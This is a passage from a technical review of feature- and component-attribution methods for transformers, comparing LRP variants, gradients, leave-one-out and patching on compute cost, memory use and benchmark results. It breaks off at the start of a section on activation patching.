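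The user also has to choose γ. For image transformers, Achtibat and colleagues searched a grid of rules and settings, a process they describe as computationally very demanding. The best combination for ViT-B-16 used γ = 0.25 in the convolutional layer and γ = 0.05 in the linear layers outside attention. Two larger transformers of the same type ended up with the same settings, but Achtibat and colleagues warn that other models may need different ones. For example, Binder and colleagues' supplement recommends γ = 1,000 for SwinV2-Tiny. A grid search is worthwhile for someone who will explain thousands of images with one model, but hardly for a single explanation.

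### When removing features is cheaper

The order in the table can reverse when the user wants to explain many outputs. To see how removing part of the prompt affects a whole answer, the user can run a transformer on the altered prompt followed by the original answer, which gives the probability of every answer token in one forward pass. A backward pass starts from a single score, so explaining 500 answer tokens separately takes 500 backward passes.

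| Features | Outputs explained | Leave-one-out | Gradient×Input or LRP-ε | Integrated Gradients, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 1 | 1,001 | 2 | 100 |
| 1,000 tokens | 500 | 1,001 | 501 | 25,050 |
| 20 sentences | 1 | 21 | 2 | 100 |
| 20 sentences | 500 | 21 | 501 | 25,050 |

All 500 outputs share one forward pass, so propagation takes 501 passes instead of 1,000. In general, leave-one-out takes fewer passes than propagation when there are fewer features than outputs to explain.

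Treating whole sentences as features reduces the number of passes for leave-one-out but doesn't help the other methods, which still compute a score for every token and then add the scores up. PromptExp gets sentence scores by adding up token scores even with its removal methods, which wastes those methods' main advantage. Removing each sentence as a whole would take fewer passes and handle redundant words better.

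Users who don't need a separate explanation for each output token can avoid most of the backward passes. Gradient×Input for a sum of outputs equals the sum of the separate explanations, and the same is true of LRP with fixed rules. One backward pass can therefore explain the total score of all 500 tokens.

Another option is to explain only a sample of the output tokens. PromptExp's version of Integrated Gradients uses either five evenly spaced tokens or the five the model gave the highest probability. Dong and colleagues found that sampling more tokens improved the results when the tokens were evenly spaced, but not when they were the most probable ones.

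Removal takes much more computation when the interface returns only text, because the model has to write a new answer to every altered prompt. With 20 sentences as features and 500-token answers, it generates 21 · 500 = 10,500 tokens. With 1,000 prompt tokens as features, it generates about half a million, and companies usually charge by the token.

### Memory and parallel execution

During an ordinary forward pass, the computer can discard each layer's activations once later layers have used them. A backward pass needs them again, so gradient-based and propagation-based methods use more memory than removal.

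Checkpointing reduces the difference in memory use. The software keeps only some of the activations and recomputes the others when the backward pass reaches them. In a network with 100 layers, it could save the activations of every tenth layer and recompute ten layers at a time, so it would hold about 20 layers' activations at once instead of 100. This requires a second forward pass, which raises the compute for LRP-ε from two units to three.

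With the best spacing of checkpoints, the memory for activations grows with the square root of the number of layers. Achtibat and colleagues give this figure in a table, although they call the growth logarithmic in the text beside it. *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation eXplains Transformers*, the documentation for AttnLRP's software library, LXT, also gives the square root. It describes computation as constant in the number of layers, which can only refer to the number of passes, because each pass takes longer in a deeper network.

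Even with checkpointing, propagation can need more memory than is available. Achtibat and colleagues tried to explain outputs of LLaMa 2-70b on a machine with four graphics processors and 160 GB of graphics memory. A removal method could handle the model's full context of 4,096 tokens, but AttnLRP ran out of memory. At two bytes per weight, the weights take up about 140 GB, which leaves only about 20 GB for everything else.

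Long prompts use more memory because attention computes a weight for every pair of tokens. With 4,096 tokens and 64 attention heads, these weights take up about 2 GB per layer. Faster implementations of attention avoid storing them all at once, but Achtibat and colleagues couldn't use one because several of the methods they compared needed the weights.

Removal can also run in parallel, because the altered inputs don't depend on each other. With enough processors, 1,001 forward passes can take little longer than one. The steps of Integrated Gradients can run in parallel too. Parallel execution shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation.

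### A rule for every operation

Most LRP software assigns rules to modules, the building blocks of a network, such as a linear layer or an attention layer. A new type of module needs a new rule, and even a familiar one may need new code if a model's developers have arranged its parts differently. According to *Always Keep Your Promises*, AttnLRP needed manual changes to go from Llama 2 to Llama 3. LXT provides a list of supported models and instructions for adding others. According to its licence note, LRP is patented and free only for personal and scientific use, which is a further obstacle for companies.

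DynamicLRP, the method that *Always Keep Your Promises* introduced in December 2025, assigns rules to basic operations on arrays of numbers instead, such as addition and matrix multiplication. It has rules for 47 of them. Any module made from these operations then works without a rule of its own. The procedure has three steps:

1. Run the model and let PyTorch, a widely used programming library, record the graph of operations that it would need for computing derivatives.
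2. Place the relevance on the chosen output and go backwards through the graph. Process an operation only after relevance has arrived from every later operation that used its result.
3. Apply the rule for that operation and pass the shares on.

The difficulty is that PyTorch stores only what the derivatives require. For a sum c = a + b, both derivatives are 1 whatever the values of a and b, so PyTorch doesn't keep these values for the backward pass. DynamicLRP needs them for its addition rule:

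R(a) = |a| / (|a| + |b|) · R(c)

When a value is missing, DynamicLRP postpones the split, which the paper calls making a "promise". It continues through the graph until it finds stored values from which it can recompute a and b. Then it splits the relevance and propagates it through the operations it had passed. In networks with residual connections, two postponed steps can each depend on the other, so DynamicLRP lets the search for stored values continue past the point the relevance has reached. It also saves the routes it finds, so explaining another input takes less time.

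The absolute values in the addition rule prevent very large shares when a and b nearly cancel, but they also change what the scores mean. If a programmer writes the example network with separate additions, so that h1 = ReLU(x1 + (−x2)), then at (2, 1) the addition rule divides h1's relevance of 1 into 0.67 for x1 and 0.33 for x2, although x2 lowered h1. The final scores are (2.67, 1.33). If the same layer is written as a matrix multiplication, LRP-ε with a tiny ε gives (4, 0). Working with basic operations saves labour but makes the scores depend more on how the code is written.

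The paper reports that DynamicLRP had a rule for 31,464 of the 31,465 operations in the graphs of 15 models. The figures for the individual models add up to 30,865, but using that total hardly changes the percentage. The models process images, text and audio, and include Mamba, a state space model. The one operation without a rule rescales weights in the audio model Wav2Vec2, so it shouldn't prevent relevance from reaching the input.

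This is good evidence that the software runs on many architectures. But the count overstates how broad the coverage is, because networks repeat the same operations in every layer, and no model in the suite used more than 26 different kinds. Coverage also doesn't measure how good the rules are. A rule that divided all relevance equally among an operation's inputs would achieve full coverage but explain very little.

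The paper's own comparisons show that broad coverage does not guarantee better attributions. In tests that removed parts of the input in order of relevance, DynamicLRP scored slightly higher than an established LRP library on VGG16 (1.77 against 1.69) and equalled AttnLRP on ViT-B-16. On Llama-3.2-1B, AttnLRP scored higher, with 3.73 against 3.18 for film reviews and 3.16 against 2.59 for Wikipedia text. The abstract's claim that DynamicLRP "matches or surpasses specialised implementations" is therefore too strong for language models.

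*autoLRP* (Alasad, 2026) runs LRP on PyTorch's graph and stops with an error if an operation has no propagation rule. This is inconvenient, but safer than silently applying an unsuitable default.

### Measured running times

*Always Keep Your Promises* also measured speed and peak memory on a graphics processor for the image classifiers VGG16 and ViT-B-16. The comparison included GradSHAP, which averages gradients at random points between the input and several baselines.

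| Method | VGG16, iterations per second | VGG16, memory | ViT-B-16, iterations per second | ViT-B-16, memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 156.83 | 0.89 GB | – | – |
| Gradient×Input | – | – | 59.89 | 2.1 GB |
| SmoothGrad | 8.90 | 0.90 GB | – | – |
| GradSHAP | – | – | 3.32 | 8.6 GB |
| Integrated Gradients | – | – | Not measurable | Over 12 GB |
| LRP from an established library | 29.41 | 1.4 GB | – | – |
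| AttnLRP | – | – | 6.02 | 0.96 GB |
| DynamicLRP | 21.79 | 2.3 GB | 9.74 | 1.6 GB |

In these measurements, LRP was five to ten times slower than a gradient, although the two should be about equally fast judging by the number of passes. The extra multiplications for some rules account for part of the difference, and the rest probably comes from software, since programmers have spent years optimising gradient computation. The paper describes DynamicLRP's overhead as "provably minimal", but its proof shows only that the running time grows with the size of the graph in the same way as that of an ordinary backward pass, so DynamicLRP could still be many times slower.

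LRP was still faster than the methods that average many gradients, but only by a factor of about two to three, much less than the 50-to-1 ratio between the pass counts of Integrated Gradients and LRP-ε.

The memory figures are harder to interpret. Integrated Gradients used more than 12 GB, which slowed the computer so much that the paper gives no speed for it. The method needs less memory if the user runs its steps one at a time and keeps only a running total. AttnLRP used less than half as much memory as Gradient×Input, although both need stored activations, so the implementations evidently differed in more than their rules.

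PromptExp reports that Llama-2 took 2.05 seconds to generate 30 tokens. Generating them and explaining five with Integrated Gradients took 3.84 seconds when the five were evenly spaced and 3.95 seconds when they were the most probable. For an answer of this length, even a method that needs many passes is fast enough for interactive use.

Differences in running time matter more in large studies. If each iteration handles one image, explaining ViT-B-16's predictions for a million images would take about 5 hours with Gradient×Input, 29 hours with DynamicLRP, 46 hours with AttnLRP and 84 hours with GradSHAP.

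## How good the explanations of inputs prove in tests

Nobody knows the correct attribution for a real network, so researchers have to test attributions against a substitute. Four are common:

- Deletion tests remove the features in the order of their scores and record how the output changes.
- Agreement with leave-one-out is the correlation between the scores and the effects of removing each feature alone.
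- Tests with known relevant features use a task in which certain words or genes ought to matter, and check whether these get the highest scores.
- Localization tests check whether the highest scores in a photograph fall on the object that the network recognised.

Each of these yardsticks favours some methods over others, and they often disagree about which method is best.

### What removal tests reward

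A deletion test usually has two runs, one that removes the most relevant features first and one that removes the least relevant first, as in Achtibat and colleagues' tests. A larger difference between the model's average outputs in the two runs gives a better score, and a random order gives a difference of about zero.

The test uses only the order of the features. In the example network, every method ranks x1 above x2. Removing x1 first takes the output from 4 to 1, and removing x2 first leaves it at 4. All the methods therefore get the same result, although their scores for x2 range from 0 to 1.

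Correlation with leave-one-out also depends on the size of the scores, but it uses leave-one-out as the correct answer. Leave-one-out gives redundant features a score of zero, so a method that shares credit among them, as Shapley values do, does worse on this test.

Both tests remove features, as prediction-based methods do. Löffler, Lai and colleagues (2022) warn in *Don't Get Me Wrong* that tests of faithfulness favour methods that use computations similar to the test's. For example, if LIME and a deletion test both grey out the same patches of an image, LIME has an advantage that has little to do with how the network treats real photographs.

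Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, give a definition of faithfulness that makes these assumptions explicit. An attribution is faithful with respect to a model, a set of interventions and a tolerance if it meets two conditions:

- Agreement: the scores predict the effects of the interventions to within the tolerance.
- Validity: the model's training has prepared it for the altered inputs.

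In the example network, the interventions for the first condition are setting x1, x2 or both to zero, which lowers the output by 3, 0 and 4, respectively. A method's prediction for each drop is the sum of the scores of the features set to zero.

| Method | Scores | Error for x1 | Error for x2 | Error for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | (3, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| LIME, weight halved per removed feature | (3.33, 0.33) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
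| Shapley values | (3.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Gradient×Input, Integrated Gradients, LRP-0, DeepLIFT | (4, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 1 | (3.33, 0.67) | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Positive-only rule | (3, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |

No pair of scores can predict all three effects exactly, because the output falls by a total of 3 when the features are removed separately but by 4 when they are removed together. LIME's largest error of 0.33 is the smallest possible, but LIME fits its scores to these same removals. Leave-one-out is perfect by definition if the test set contains only single removals, and every method that conserves the output is perfect if the set contains only the removal of both features.

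The second condition is harder to meet because, as Madsen and colleagues point out, the usual replacements, such as zero vectors or random tokens, are unlike the training data. The problem gets worse during a deletion test because each step removes more of the input.

Their remedy is to train the model on masked text. Steerling-8B, a language model from their company, Guide Labs, was trained to fill in texts with any share of the tokens masked, from none to all, so replacing a token with the mask gives it a familiar kind of input. The definition suits their own model, but it is reasonable for any removal test to require that the model be familiar with such inputs. Most of the models in published comparisons don't meet this condition.

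Leave-one-out is also not an ideal standard for comparison, even when it meets that condition. A model that is good at filling gaps can often infer a hidden word from its neighbours, so a word that the model uses may still score close to zero.

### Leave-one-out against LRP

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025), by Weiqiu You and colleagues, asks how well LRP approximates leave-one-out. It begins with a flaw in AttnLRP's rule for products, which gives each of two factors half of the relevance. The product x1·x2·x3 at (2, 3, 4) equals 24, and a program can compute it in two ways:

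- As (x1·x2)·x3: the last multiplication gives 12 to x3 and 12 to the product of the other two, which then splits into 6 and 6. The scores are (6, 6, 12).
- As x1·(x2·x3): now x1 gets 12, and the other two get 6 each. The scores are (12, 6, 6).

Leave-one-out gives every factor 24 in both cases, because setting any factor to zero reduces the product from 24 to zero. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives each factor 8. AttnLRP's rule would also give each factor 8, a third of the product, if the software treated the calculation as a single product of three factors.

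Weiqiu You and colleagues tested whether the order of multiplication affects attribution scores in a trained model. They built a small attention network that classified handwritten digits with 85% accuracy. It had no softmax, so attention was a plain product of queries, keys and values, and the multiplications could run in either order with the same weights and outputs. AttnLRP's scores for the two orders had a correlation of 0.79, while the scores of Integrated Gradients and leave-one-out didn't change.

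This proves that the rule depends on the order of the calculation, but it doesn't show how much that matters in practice. Ordinary transformers apply softmax between the two multiplications, so swapping their order would change the function.

Neither method agreed with leave-one-out on this network. The correlation was −0.37 for Integrated Gradients, and 0.07 or −0.07 for AttnLRP, depending on the order. The negative values are hard to interpret because the researchers first divided each set of scores by its sum. Dividing by a negative sum reverses the sign of every score in the set, which also reverses the sign of the correlation.

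The second experiment used BERT-base, a language model with 12 layers, on two sets of film reviews. The SST set consists of single sentences, and the IMDB set contains much longer reviews. The researchers removed a word by hiding it from the attention layers.

| Method | SST, correlation with leave-one-out | SST, deletion test | IMDB, correlation with leave-one-out | IMDB, deletion test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
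| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

On SST, CP-LRP agrees with leave-one-out far better than AttnLRP does, but AttnLRP does slightly better in the deletion test. The paper says that CP-LRP lags behind AttnLRP in such tests. This is true on SST, but CP-LRP is ahead on IMDB.

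On IMDB, leave-one-out scores less than half as much as either version of LRP, even though the deletion test also works by removing words. Reviewers usually state their verdict several times in a long review, so removing one word changes the prediction little, and leave-one-out ranks many important words barely above unimportant ones. Ancona and colleagues saw the same effect with the pixels of a handwritten digit. Low agreement with leave-one-out is therefore weak evidence against a method when the input contains many redundant features.

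On SST, different methods came first in the two runs of the deletion test. Leave-one-out kept the output highest when the least relevant words were deleted first, with an average of 1.11 compared with 0.88 for AttnLRP. When the most relevant words were deleted first, AttnLRP lowered the output most, to 0.05 compared with 0.33 for leave-one-out. The final scores of 0.78, 0.79 and 0.83 are too close to rank the three methods, especially without margins of error.

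### Why CP-LRP comes closer

Weiqiu You and colleagues suspect that AttnLRP's softmax rule is at fault, for two reasons. First, softmax gives equal weights to tokens with equal matching scores, even if all the scores are zero, so relevance can reach tokens that provided no evidence. Second, the rule relies on the slope of softmax at the current scores, which doesn't predict what happens when a token is removed entirely. CP-LRP avoids both problems because it sends no relevance through softmax.

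Switching from AttnLRP to CP-LRP improved the correlation with leave-one-out most when the switch was made in the middle and later layers. On SST, the gain from changing a single layer was largest around layers 6 and 10. AttnLRP's treatment could be better in the earlier layers.

However, CP-LRP drops the softmax rule and also gives the values all the relevance instead of half, so the experiment can't show which change helped.

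The attention layer used earlier to compare the two rule sets shows how both matter. The output there was 6, the first token's value was 8, and the second token contributed only its query. If the layer has no biases, the methods give these scores:

| Method | Token 1 | Token 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, token hidden from attention | 6 | −2 |
| Leave-one-out, token replaced with zeros | 6 | 2 |
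| CP-LRP | 6 | 0 |
| AttnLRP | 3.41 | 0.41 |

Hiding the second token gives the first one all the attention, so the output rises to 8. Replacing the second token with zeros removes its influence on the attention weights, so the output falls to 4. The same token has a negative or a positive effect depending on how it is removed, and a researcher who correlates scores with leave-one-out effects has to choose which one to treat as correct. CP-LRP comes closer to both effects than AttnLRP, mainly because it doesn't take half of the first token's relevance away from its value.

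The paper acknowledges that it covers only one invented example, one small attention network and BERT, which dates from 2018, and that it studies only the attention layers under particular LRP rules. It also acknowledges that hiding words may produce inputs unlike the training data, and that it offers no remedy. It suggests treating a whole attention block as a single step, much as users of LRP merge batch normalisation into the neighbouring layer, but doesn't try it.

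### Finding the subject of a verb

Explanations can be tested against grammar, without removing any of the input. In "The keys to the cabinet are", the verb is plural because of "keys", so an explanation of why a model prefers "are" to "is" should point to that word. Arras and colleagues used this principle to build a benchmark of 29,000 samples from naturally occurring sentences. They identified the subject of each verb with a parser, a program that analyses grammar. They then explained the difference between the logits of the verb's singular and plural forms, using only samples for which the model preferred the correct form.

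The table shows how often one of the two highest-scoring tokens belonged to the subject. The paper refers to CP-LRP as LRP.

| Method | BERT base | BERT large | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | – | – | 0.867 | 0.885 | 0.690 | 0.614 |
| CP-LRP | 0.688 | 0.560 | 0.738 | 0.823 | 0.690 | 0.747 |
| AttnLRP | 0.775 | 0.641 | 0.705 | 0.779 | 0.884 | 0.885 |
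| Gradient | 0.775 | 0.555 | 0.592 | 0.579 | 0.283 | 0.275 |
| Gradient×Input | 0.292 | 0.212 | 0.262 | 0.321 | 0.365 | 0.377 |
| Random scores | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.277 | 0.277 | 0.241 | 0.241 |

AttnLRP is clearly best on the two Llama models. On GPT-2, it comes third, behind ALTI-Logit and CP-LRP. The plain gradient does as well as AttnLRP on BERT base but hardly better than chance on Llama. Arras and colleagues can't explain why the ranking changes so much between models with similar components, so for now a method's good result on one family of models is a poor guide to how it will do on another.

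Two further measures, the rank of the highest-scoring subject token and the share of positive relevance that falls on the subject, give similar results. That share was never above 41% for any method or model, so most of the positive relevance went to other words. Some of that is surely noise, but some may be correct. In "Many keys are", for example, the benchmark counts relevance on "many" as an error, although the word also signals a plural and a model can rightly use it. In some Llama examples, ALTI-Logit gave high scores to both the subject and the marker that opens the text, and the benchmark doesn't show whether the model used this marker.

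A fourth measure required positive scores for the subject and zero or negative scores for every other token. All the methods did about as well as random scores or worse. The plain gradient gives unsigned scores, so it was right only about the subject's own tokens, and it got 0.041 on BERT. A method that scored every token zero would have got 0.959. The researchers rightly conclude that the assumption behind this measure is wrong.

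Errors in the annotations can matter as much as the choice of measure. An earlier benchmark of this kind always marked the first subject in the sentence, even if it belonged to a different verb. On that benchmark, ALTI-Logit had an average reciprocal rank of about 0.60 on GPT-2 small, where 1 means that a subject token always ranks first. With the correct subjects, Arras and colleagues got 0.81.

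Two of the paper's five authors also co-wrote AttnLRP, which calls for some caution, though they report that it lost on GPT-2. They left out Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad because users can't tune these methods' settings without known answers, and prediction-based methods partly because they require more computation. The benchmark therefore shows that propagation can beat simple gradients, but not how it compares with prediction-based methods.

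### Models of single cells

Biology provides both kinds of test. Some recent models process the gene activity of a single cell much as a language model processes text. Cell2Sentence lists the names of the most active genes in order of activity, and scGPT combines each gene's name with its measured activity. In *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026) used LRP to explain how classifiers built on these models recognise cell types.

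They first ran a deletion test on three models. Cell2Sentence appears twice, because its versions use different language models, Pythia-410M and Gemma2-2B.

| Method | Cell2Sentence, Pythia | Cell2Sentence, Gemma | scGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP with CP-LRP's attention rule | 1.198 | 1.085 | 4.948 |
| LRP with AttnLRP's attention rules | 1.283 | 0.945 | 5.140 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.160 | 0.068 | −1.576 |
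| Gradient×Input | −0.600 | −0.121 | 0.268 |
| Attention rollout | 0.017 | −0.002 | 0.885 |
| Random order | 0.013 | 0.005 | −0.008 |

LRP comes first on every model under either set of attention rules. Its lead over Integrated Gradients is small on Pythia but very large on the other two models. The better rule set differs between models, and the researchers chose it using this same test, so the higher LRP figure in each column slightly overstates its performance. The result is more convincing because LRP also comes first with the lower figure. The first author has herself developed a version of LRP for state space models. The comparison includes no prediction-based method.

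The known relevant features here are marker genes, whose activity biologists use to identify cell types. Ranking genes by LRP score identified them much better than ranking by activity did. For the finer subtypes of blood cells, the scores matched the marker genes better when the classifier was right than when it was wrong. This suggests that the scores reflect something about the quality of the prediction, and not only which genes are biologically plausible.

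In a second study, the researchers generated artificial cells with 128 genes, so they knew exactly which genes regulate which. They trained a model to predict what happens when an experimenter changes the activity of one gene, and compared LRP's scores with the true network. The scores matched the network much less well than the raw data did. However, the model had learned the network imperfectly. Its error, averaged over all genes, was 0.855, larger than the 0.606 of a baseline that predicts the same average response to every change. The poor match therefore doesn't count against LRP, because a faithful explanation of this model would also differ from the true network.

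In this test, the paper does include removal. Blanking out the input that tells the model which gene has changed gave nearly the same results as LRP's scores for that input in all three comparisons with the true network. It also takes little compute, because there is only one input to blank out. Masking individual genes in the control cells worked less well, and matched the true network barely better than chance.

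The choice of random baseline also matters. In one check, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues assumed that an analyst knew the true regulators of only six strongly responding genes per experiment. LRP's scores easily beat randomly chosen targets, but they didn't significantly beat artificial networks in which every gene kept its number of connections and had different partners. The scores had found genes that respond strongly rather than those that the changed gene regulates directly.

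### Locating objects in photographs

Localization tests have an older weakness, because the object in a photograph tends to be large and in the middle. Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026), in *HiLRP*, measured the effect of this on a set of ImageNet photographs. A blurred spot in the centre of the frame, made without using the picture or the network, scored higher than every attribution method they tested on two common measures of overlap with the object.

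HiLRP extends LRP to vision transformers that shrink their grid of image patches from stage to stage. It sorts a network's operations into four types, with one propagation rule for each, and uses CP-LRP's rule for attention. The researchers compared it with 14 earlier methods on two convolutional networks and eight vision transformers. Their main test, the pointing game, checks whether the highest-scoring pixel lies on the object. The table gives the results of seven methods on the eight transformers.

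| Method | Family | Average | Lowest | Model with the lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiLRP | Propagation-based | 0.91 | 0.70 | ViT-B |
| AttnLRP | Propagation-based | 0.88 | 0.78 | ViT-B |
| Grad-CAM | Gradient-based | 0.87 | 0.55 | EfficientViT-B2 |
| SmoothGrad | Gradient-based | 0.87 | 0.70 | MaxViT-S |
| LIME | Prediction-based | 0.86 | 0.80 | EfficientViT-B1, MaxViT-S |
| Occlusion | Prediction-based | 0.81 | 0.66 | MaxViT-S |
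| Integrated Gradients | Gradient-based | 0.73 | 0.58 | DeiT-B |

Nishankar and colleagues conclude that no earlier method is reliable on all families of vision transformers. Grad-CAM, for example, needs a final map of features that some of these networks don't have, and on EfficientViT-B2 it did worse than a randomly placed point. The objects must cover more than half of the picture on average, so a random point would usually land on one, and a score of 0.7 is less impressive than it sounds.

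The conclusion doesn't fit LIME, which never scored below 0.80. HiLRP has the highest average, but the paper's claim that it has the smallest spread contradicts the reported scores, which range from 0.70 to 0.98 for HiLRP and from 0.80 to 0.90 for LIME. With only 100 images per model, differences of a few hundredths mean little, but LIME's lead over HiLRP on ViT-B, 0.87 to 0.70, is too large to be chance. A user who has the computing power to run LIME and needs acceptable results on an unfamiliar network could reasonably prefer it to a propagation method with a higher average.

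Localization tests also don't measure whether the scores add up to the logit. The researchers applied AttnLRP to five of these networks without adding rules for the steps that shrink the grid. The relevance at the image summed to zero on four of them and to three times the logit on the fifth. The maps still scored between 0.80 and 0.98 in the pointing game, because a map that sums to zero still has a highest point. HiLRP's own sums on the five networks are better than zero, at 13% to 77% of the logit, but the paper's term "conservation-valid" fits the method only loosely.

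### A metric that barely moves

The same paper examines Faithfulness Correlation, a popular measure that correlates the scores of removed regions with the resulting change in the output. Across 118 combinations of model and method, the average correlation lay between −0.072 and 0.085, while the correlation typically varied by 0.23 from one image to the next. Nishankar and colleagues conclude that the measure can't separate good methods from bad ones. They attribute this to the robustness of modern vision transformers, whose output hardly changes when a region is removed.

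They are right about a single image. An average over 100 images is less noisy, with a standard error of about 0.023, so the most extreme averages are probably not due to chance alone. But differences this small have little practical use. If the explanation is correct, the same problem will affect other tests that remove one region at a time from the inputs to these networks.

The researchers prefer to test agreement with Shapley values, which they estimated by removing segments of the image in 64 random orders. On three models, HiLRP's rank correlation with these values was between 0.42 and 0.53, compared with 0.19 to 0.28 for Integrated Gradients. Grad-CAM matched HiLRP within the margin of error on two of the models, but its correlation was only 0.08 on EfficientViT-B2. These results support HiLRP on a measure that it doesn't compute itself. But Shapley values also come from outputs on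 altered images, so the problem of unfamiliar inputs remains.

That last comparison omits prediction-based methods, as do those by Arras and colleagues and by Rezaei Jafari and colleagues. When researchers include these methods, they are often competitive, as KernelSHAP and AtMan were in some of Achtibat and colleagues' tests. The evidence that propagation outperforms gradient-based methods on transformers is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it outperforms prediction-based methods.

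### People as judges

People can also judge explanations. Löffler and colleagues distinguish between testing whether someone can understand an explanation quickly and asking for an opinion on its quality. Both are expensive to run on a large scale, and both measure something other than faithfulness. For the classifier that recognised horses by a watermark, a faithful map highlights the watermark, but a judge who expects to see the horse highlighted would mark it down. The same judge would approve of a method that always highlighted the horse, even though it would hide the classifier's fault. Localization tests, which compare explanations with boxes that people have drawn around objects, have the same weakness, which is why Löffler and colleagues count them among the human-based tests.

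Tests with people are still useful. If an explanation is meant to help a doctor or an auditor notice errors, the right test is whether they notice more errors with it than without it. A high score in a deletion test can't show this, because someone may misread even a faithful map.

Researchers more often use several automatic tests together. Löffler and colleagues applied six to nine attribution methods from all three families to networks that classify or segment time series, such as sensor readings. They tested the explanations for faithfulness, localization, dependence on the network's weights, differences between classes, robustness to small changes in the input, and consistency within a class. No method was consistently best. The results of the six tests were also almost uncorrelated, so a method's success in one test hardly predicted how it would do in another.

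## Attributing an output to components inside the model

Attribution can score a model's internal components instead of its inputs. In a transformer, these are mainly attention heads and feed-forward (MLP) blocks. Each head and block reads from the residual stream, a running sum that passes through all the layers, and adds its own output to it. Researchers can use the same three kinds of method to find the components behind a behaviour.

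### Three ways to score a component

All three methods compare an original prompt x with a similar prompt x′ that has a different answer. They explain a metric L, such as the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the wrong one. Component n has activation n(x) on the original prompt.

Activation patching runs the model on x but replaces the activation of n with its value from x′:

score = L(x, with n(x′) in place of n(x)) − L(x)

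This is leave-one-out applied to components, with the second prompt as the baseline. It takes one forward pass per component, so the attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B alone require 1,024 passes per prompt.

Attribution patching estimates the same effect from the gradient on the original prompt:

score = (n(x′) − n(x)) · ∂L/∂n

In *RelP*, Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) replace the gradient with a coefficient from LRP and call the result relevance patching, or RelP:

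score = (n(x′) − n(x)) · c(n)

Here c(n) is the factor by which LRP multiplies an activation to get its relevance. Attribution patching and RelP each need two forward passes and one backward pass, however many components there are.

In the example network, the three methods agree because the output is a plain sum of the two neurons. With (2, 1) as the original input and (0, 0) as the other, all three give h1 a score of −1 and h2 a score of −3.

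The methods disagree when a nonlinear operation follows the component. Suppose a normalisation layer divides the activations (7, 1) by their root mean square, 5. The metric is the first output, 7/5 = 1.4, and the component to patch is the first activation, 7.

| Replacement for the 7 | Activation patching | Attribution patching | RelP |
|---|---|---|---|
| −7 | −2.8 | −0.056 | −2.8 |
| 1 | −0.4 | −0.024 | −1.2 |

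The gradient is only 0.004, because raising the 7 also raises the number that divides it. Attribution patching therefore misses nearly the whole effect. RelP holds the divisor constant at 5, so its coefficient is 1/5. This gives the exact effect of replacing 7 with −7, which leaves the divisor at 5. When 1 replaces 7, the divisor falls to 1, and RelP's estimate is three times too large. RelP should therefore work best when the second prompt changes the direction of the activations but not their overall size, as swapping two names in a sentence probably does.

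### How closely RelP matches activation patching

Jafari and colleagues tested the estimates on indirect object identification, a standard task. A model has to complete a sentence such as "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a ball to" with the right name, "Anna". They used eight models and 100 pairs of prompts, with the two names' roles swapped in the second prompt of each pair. They then measured how strongly each method's scores correlated with those of activation patching. AtP stands for attribution patching.

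| Model | MLP outputs, AtP / RelP | Attention outputs, AtP / RelP | Residual stream, AtP / RelP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195 / 0.992 | 0.979 / 0.962 | 0.753 / 0.968 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.551 / 0.993 | 0.961 / 0.982 | 0.671 / 0.884 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 / 0.956 | 0.461 / 0.965 | 0.740 / 0.853 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.507 / 0.967 | 0.981 / 0.986 | 0.728 / 0.898 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.501 / 0.948 | 0.879 / 0.903 | 0.695 / 0.874 |
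| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.717 / 0.981 | 0.933 / 0.965 | 0.684 / 0.922 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 / 0.622 | 0.395 / 0.569 | 0.230 / 0.549 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 / 0.952 | 0.942 / 0.956 | 0.391 / 0.769 |

RelP does better than attribution patching in 23 of the 24 comparisons, using the same number of passes. The paper's abstract gives the MLP result for GPT-2 Large, which is the most extreme in the table, but the gains for MLP outputs and the residual stream are large in most models. For attention outputs, attribution patching already did well in six of the eight models, so RelP improved on it only a little, and RelP did slightly worse on GPT-2 Small.

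RelP's correlations are lower for Qwen2-7B, the largest model in the test, at only 0.55 to 0.62. This matters because people most need estimates that take little compute when models are large. The test included only one model of this size, so it is unclear whether the drop comes from size or from something particular to Qwen2-7B.

The correlation also ignores scale. An estimate that was always a third of the true effect would score a perfect 1.

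RelP uses the rules described earlier for normalisation, activation functions and gates, but Jafari and colleagues applied no special rule to attention in these experiments. The GPT-2 and Pythia models have no gates, so on them RelP differs from attribution patching only in its rules for normalisation and activation functions. The likely reason RelP is accurate here is that these two rules remove the gradient's worst errors. Conservation can't be the reason, because relevance is not conserved in the attention layers without an attention rule. According to Jafari and colleagues, their co-author Neel Nanda, who introduced attribution patching, had already blamed layer normalisation for that method's failures in the residual stream.

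### What activation patching itself depends on

Activation patching measures a real change in the output, which makes it a good reference, but its result depends on how the researcher sets up the experiment.

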